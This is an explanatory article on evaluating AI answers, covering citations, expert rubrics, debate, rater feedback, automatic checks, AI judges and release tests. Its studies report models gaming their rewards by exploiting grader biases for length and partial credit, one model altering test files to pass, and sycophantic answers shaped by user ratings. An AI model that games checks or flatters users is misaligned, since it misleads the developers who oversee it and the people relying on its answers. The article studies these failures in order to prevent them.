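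A real quotation can still support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The right answer was harder to support because few web pages state that the drink does not give people wings. A quotation may also come from a study that other researchers failed to repeat. Some true claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, could not be shown by any short passage.

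How many errors raters catch depends greatly on the kind of help they get. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30 per cent of them wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The false approval rates in the table are calculated from the published averages.

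| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 60% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, because people who read the explanations approved almost everything and most of the facts were right. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer, but they asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway, and a model told to look for mistakes might have done better. People who saw the three paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers, about 16 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for people with the whole article.

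Quotations help only people who read them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on sources less than 25 per cent of the time, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64 per cent of participants opened both passages of evidence for every claim. Raters whose job is to check an answer are therefore likely to get more from a quotation than users who press thumbs up in passing.

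### Criteria written by experts

When graders give an answer one overall score, a good impression of one quality can hide a fault in another. Experts can instead list what a good answer to a particular question needs, and graders can mark each item as met or not met. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by doctors.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for training:

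reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In one version, an essential item has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a likely fault 0.9. Suppose the criteria for the passport question are giving the right waiting time (essential), mentioning urgent renewals (important), mentioning the fee (optional) and not inventing a source. The correct but bare answer "ten weeks" earns 1.9 out of 2.9. An answer that wrongly says "six weeks" but meets the other three criteria earns the same score, so whoever sets the weights decides how much extra detail can make up for a wrong fact.

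Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the AI grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its overall impression of the answer | 23.9% |
| Its overall impression, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by doctors | 34.8% |
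| Criteria written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the researchers' main experiments, criteria written for each question worked better than a single list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", used for every question. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the main tests, so the trained models may partly have learned to give answers that it scores highly.

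Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for this problem at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models against either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger grader, then had three leading models from different companies check the results. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three checkers.

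| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The graders gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for statements that an answer only implied, and for text that was merely on the right topic.

The criteria caused a second problem, which a better grader did not solve. After training on medical questions with the stronger grader, the three checkers preferred the new model's answers 85.8 per cent of the time when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4 per cent of the time when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the weight in these criteria was for including something, and only 8.6 per cent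 was for being correct or avoiding faults. An answer can meet a criterion such as "states the waiting time" by saying "six weeks" or "ten weeks", even if that time is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues have not tested whether different weights would prevent the decline, and all their judges were language models.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that doctors also disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. The main practical gain may be that experts need to write the criteria only once. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a language model applied 41,180 criteria based on HealthBench to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, far more than a few doctors could have marked by hand.

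### Critiques and debates

In a debate, two language models defend different answers and a person decides between them, so the person doesn't have to think of the objections alone. Researchers proposed this in 2018 on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. In one question, people had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose an answer, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A comparison group instead heard from a single AI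 adviser that defended one answer, right or wrong.

| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the people in that group started below the 50 per cent they would have scored by guessing. A debate that only shook their confidence enough to make them guess would have produced about half of the improvement. With only 80 to 90 people in each group, the final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 per cent are too close to show that debate is better than a single adviser.

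Voting worked better than discussion. When people talked the question over after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent. Their confidence was more useful than their discussion, because those who were at least 75 per cent sure after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone. Developers could therefore train on the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert.

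Earlier results also favour debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people who accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and people who doubted it. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser did, but the benefit was greatest for those who accepted the consensus. The sceptics changed their minds in much the same way under both methods.

### Telling judges whether they were right

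People who rate answers for months may never find out which of their ratings were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do find out. Students first answered 30 questions in subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that had been told to defend a particular answer. In the third experiment, the chatbot was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table shows how often it persuaded students to abandon that answer.

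| Feedback to the student | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, whether the chatbot had a perfect record or a hopeless one made no reliable difference to how much students relied on it. With feedback, they relied on the bad chatbot less than half as often. But they also came to trust the good one more, so they were more likely to give up a correct answer the first time it gave them a wrong one. Students learned from feedback how far to trust this chatbot, but they did not get better at checking what it told them.

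Feedback also worked less well when students were unsure. In the first experiment, students had little confidence on the fifth question, and 61 per cent still accepted the chatbot's answer after it had just been wrong four times. In the second experiment, where students got no feedback, 89 per cent accepted it.

A company could apply this by mixing questions with known answers into raters' work and telling them immediately whether they judged the system's answer correctly. Jones and colleagues did not test this on paid raters, however. Each round of training also changes the system, so a rater's sense of when to trust it would soon be out of date. The test questions would have to include some that the system gets wrong convincingly, or raters would learn to catch only the easy mistakes.

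### Checks that need no rater

When a program checks an answer, as in maths and coding, a confident or agreeable tone does not affect the result. A program can also check part of an answer, such as whether a quotation appears in its source.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares such checks with an AI judge on competition-style maths problems. It reports that a model trained with the answer checker reached 77.3 per cent accuracy on new problems, while the best accuracy with a weaker language model as the judge was 72.6 per cent. However, the difference in reward between the training problems and new ones was larger with the checker than with the AI judge, which suggests that the model had partly learned the particular problems it practised on.

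A check also misses whatever it doesn't measure. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program can pass a few easy tests and fail the rest, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. One of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied had learned to pass tests by altering the test files, so developers need to keep checks where the model can't change them. In an answer to a question about grief, a helpline's phone number may be the only thing to check.

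### AI judges and whose judgement they inherit

For questions without a checkable answer, developers can use a language model as the judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, and developers train the reward model on these choices instead of people's. An AI judge is cheaper than human raters and doesn't get tired, but it has biases that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

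Kenton and colleagues saw this happen with their AI judge. As training went on, the judge gave higher rewards while the share of correct solutions fell. They then added a critic, a second copy of the model under training, whose task was to persuade the judge that each solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solution, the model that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. The peak was only 2 percentage points higher than without the critic, but the stability matters more in practice because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

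The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critique helped an AI judge in three of the five pairs of models they tested, mainly by reducing how often the judge approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule,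 but Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for AI judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

An AI judge still depends on human judgement. The people who write its principles decide what it should look for, but a principle such as "be helpful" can be interpreted in many ways. The judge's interpretation depends on the text it learned from and the ratings used in its training. If those raters liked long answers, the judge may score them higher too. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, experts or stronger language models wrote the reference answers, another model turned these into criteria, and GPT-4o-mini applied them. In most of that work, a doctor's opinion could affect the reward only through the reference answer.

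Extra AI judges help only if they make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges also tend to overlook corrections they could not have made themselves. Written principles have one clear advantage over ratings. Anyone can read them and object, which is much harder to do with the combined tastes of thousands of anonymous contractors.

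### Should people record only what is wrong?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. What makes one answer better depends on who is asking and why, so no number of comparisons can capture it fully. Cheng thinks faults are easier to specify because each one either applies or doesn't, people can check for it on its own, and it remains a fault in every context. Prohibiting a fault therefore rules out some answers for good, and after enough prohibitions, only acceptable answers remain. Cheng adds that this would avoid sycophancy, which arises when people choose the more agreeable of two answers.

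The paper contains no new experiments, but it cites several methods that learn from bad examples alone. In one, researchers penalised wrong solutions to maths problems without rewarding right ones, and the model did as well as with standard reinforcement learning.

Cheng is right that preferences depend on context, but so do many faults. "Six weeks" used to be the right waiting time and is now wrong, and a dose that is safe for an adult may harm a child. Ruling out answers also doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good. If a model never learned someone's birthday, ruling out some wrong dates still leaves it guessing among the rest. The maths result doesn't contradict this, because penalising wrong solutions helps if many of the model's other solutions are right. An automatic check had also identified the wrong solutions, so people didn't have to find them.

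The more serious difficulty is that people cannot reject a fault they don't see. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already judging whether answers were right or wrong, and they approved most of the wrong ones. Asking people to look for faults doesn't prevent sycophancy either. A user who believes that a passport takes six weeks will mark a correct answer of "ten weeks" as wrong, and the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was trained on thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up ratings.

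Mahmoud and colleagues take the opposite view, pointing out that an expert can name the facts an answer should contain but can hardly name every way it might mislead. Even so, their results support part of Cheng's advice, since criteria that gave little weight to faults led to longer and less accurate answers.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions for safety, accuracy and consistency. This narrower proposal makes sense for faults that somebody can reliably check, such as an invented quotation. Recording these faults separately would stop a pleasant tone from making up for them. But the benefit comes from being able to check the fault, not from the negative wording. "The quotation appears in the source" is as easy to verify as "the quotation is invented", and Gunjal and colleagues worded their faults positively, as things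 the answer avoids.

### Precautions around the feedback loop

Developers can limit the damage from raters' remaining mistakes. The simplest precaution is to keep some questions with independently established answers out of training and test the model on them. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward kept rising to the end. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A developer who watched only the reward would have released the worse version. Held-back ratings from the same raters would be less useful because they would share the bias of the training ratings.

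A second precaution is to use several rewards, so that no single one dominates. Which answer scores highest then depends on how developers combine them. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and warmth 0.3. A correct but plain answer that scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for warmth gets a weighted total of 0.59, while a friendly but mistaken one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.62.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Warmth counts only if accuracy is at least 0.7 |
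|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Friendly but mistaken | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The weighted sum favours the mistake, while the threshold prevents warmth from making up for it. Han and colleagues suggested a rule of this kind for Meta's heart ratings, and the penalty for agreeing with false premises is another way to offset a known bias. Both need a reliable measure of the quality they protect. A convincing mistake that scores well on accuracy will still pass the threshold.

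Later outcomes can reveal what an immediate rating misses. The developers of the passport chatbot could pick users at random and ask them three months later when their passport arrived. The replies would come too late to guide each round of training, but they could show which kinds of answer earn a thumbs up and then turn out badly. But many people won't reply, and those who missed a flight may be more likely to reply than those whose passport came on time.

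Finally, developers can run tests that block a release if the system fails them, concentrating on situations where a fault is likely. Suppose a chatbot gives in 5 per cent of the time when a user insists on something false, and users do this in 1 conversation in 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, developers would need to check about 6,000 ordinary conversations, but only about 60 written to provoke it.

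Developers should decide what counts as failure before they see the results. Otherwise they can talk themselves into a release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it gave favourable user ratings more weight than its testers' doubts. Control limits, as used in factories, can help show whether a slightly worse result is more than chance. The test questions also need replacing, because a system that developers keep adjusting until it passes may have learned only the test. Developers can test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and vague complaints from experienced testers are a good place to start looking for new ones.
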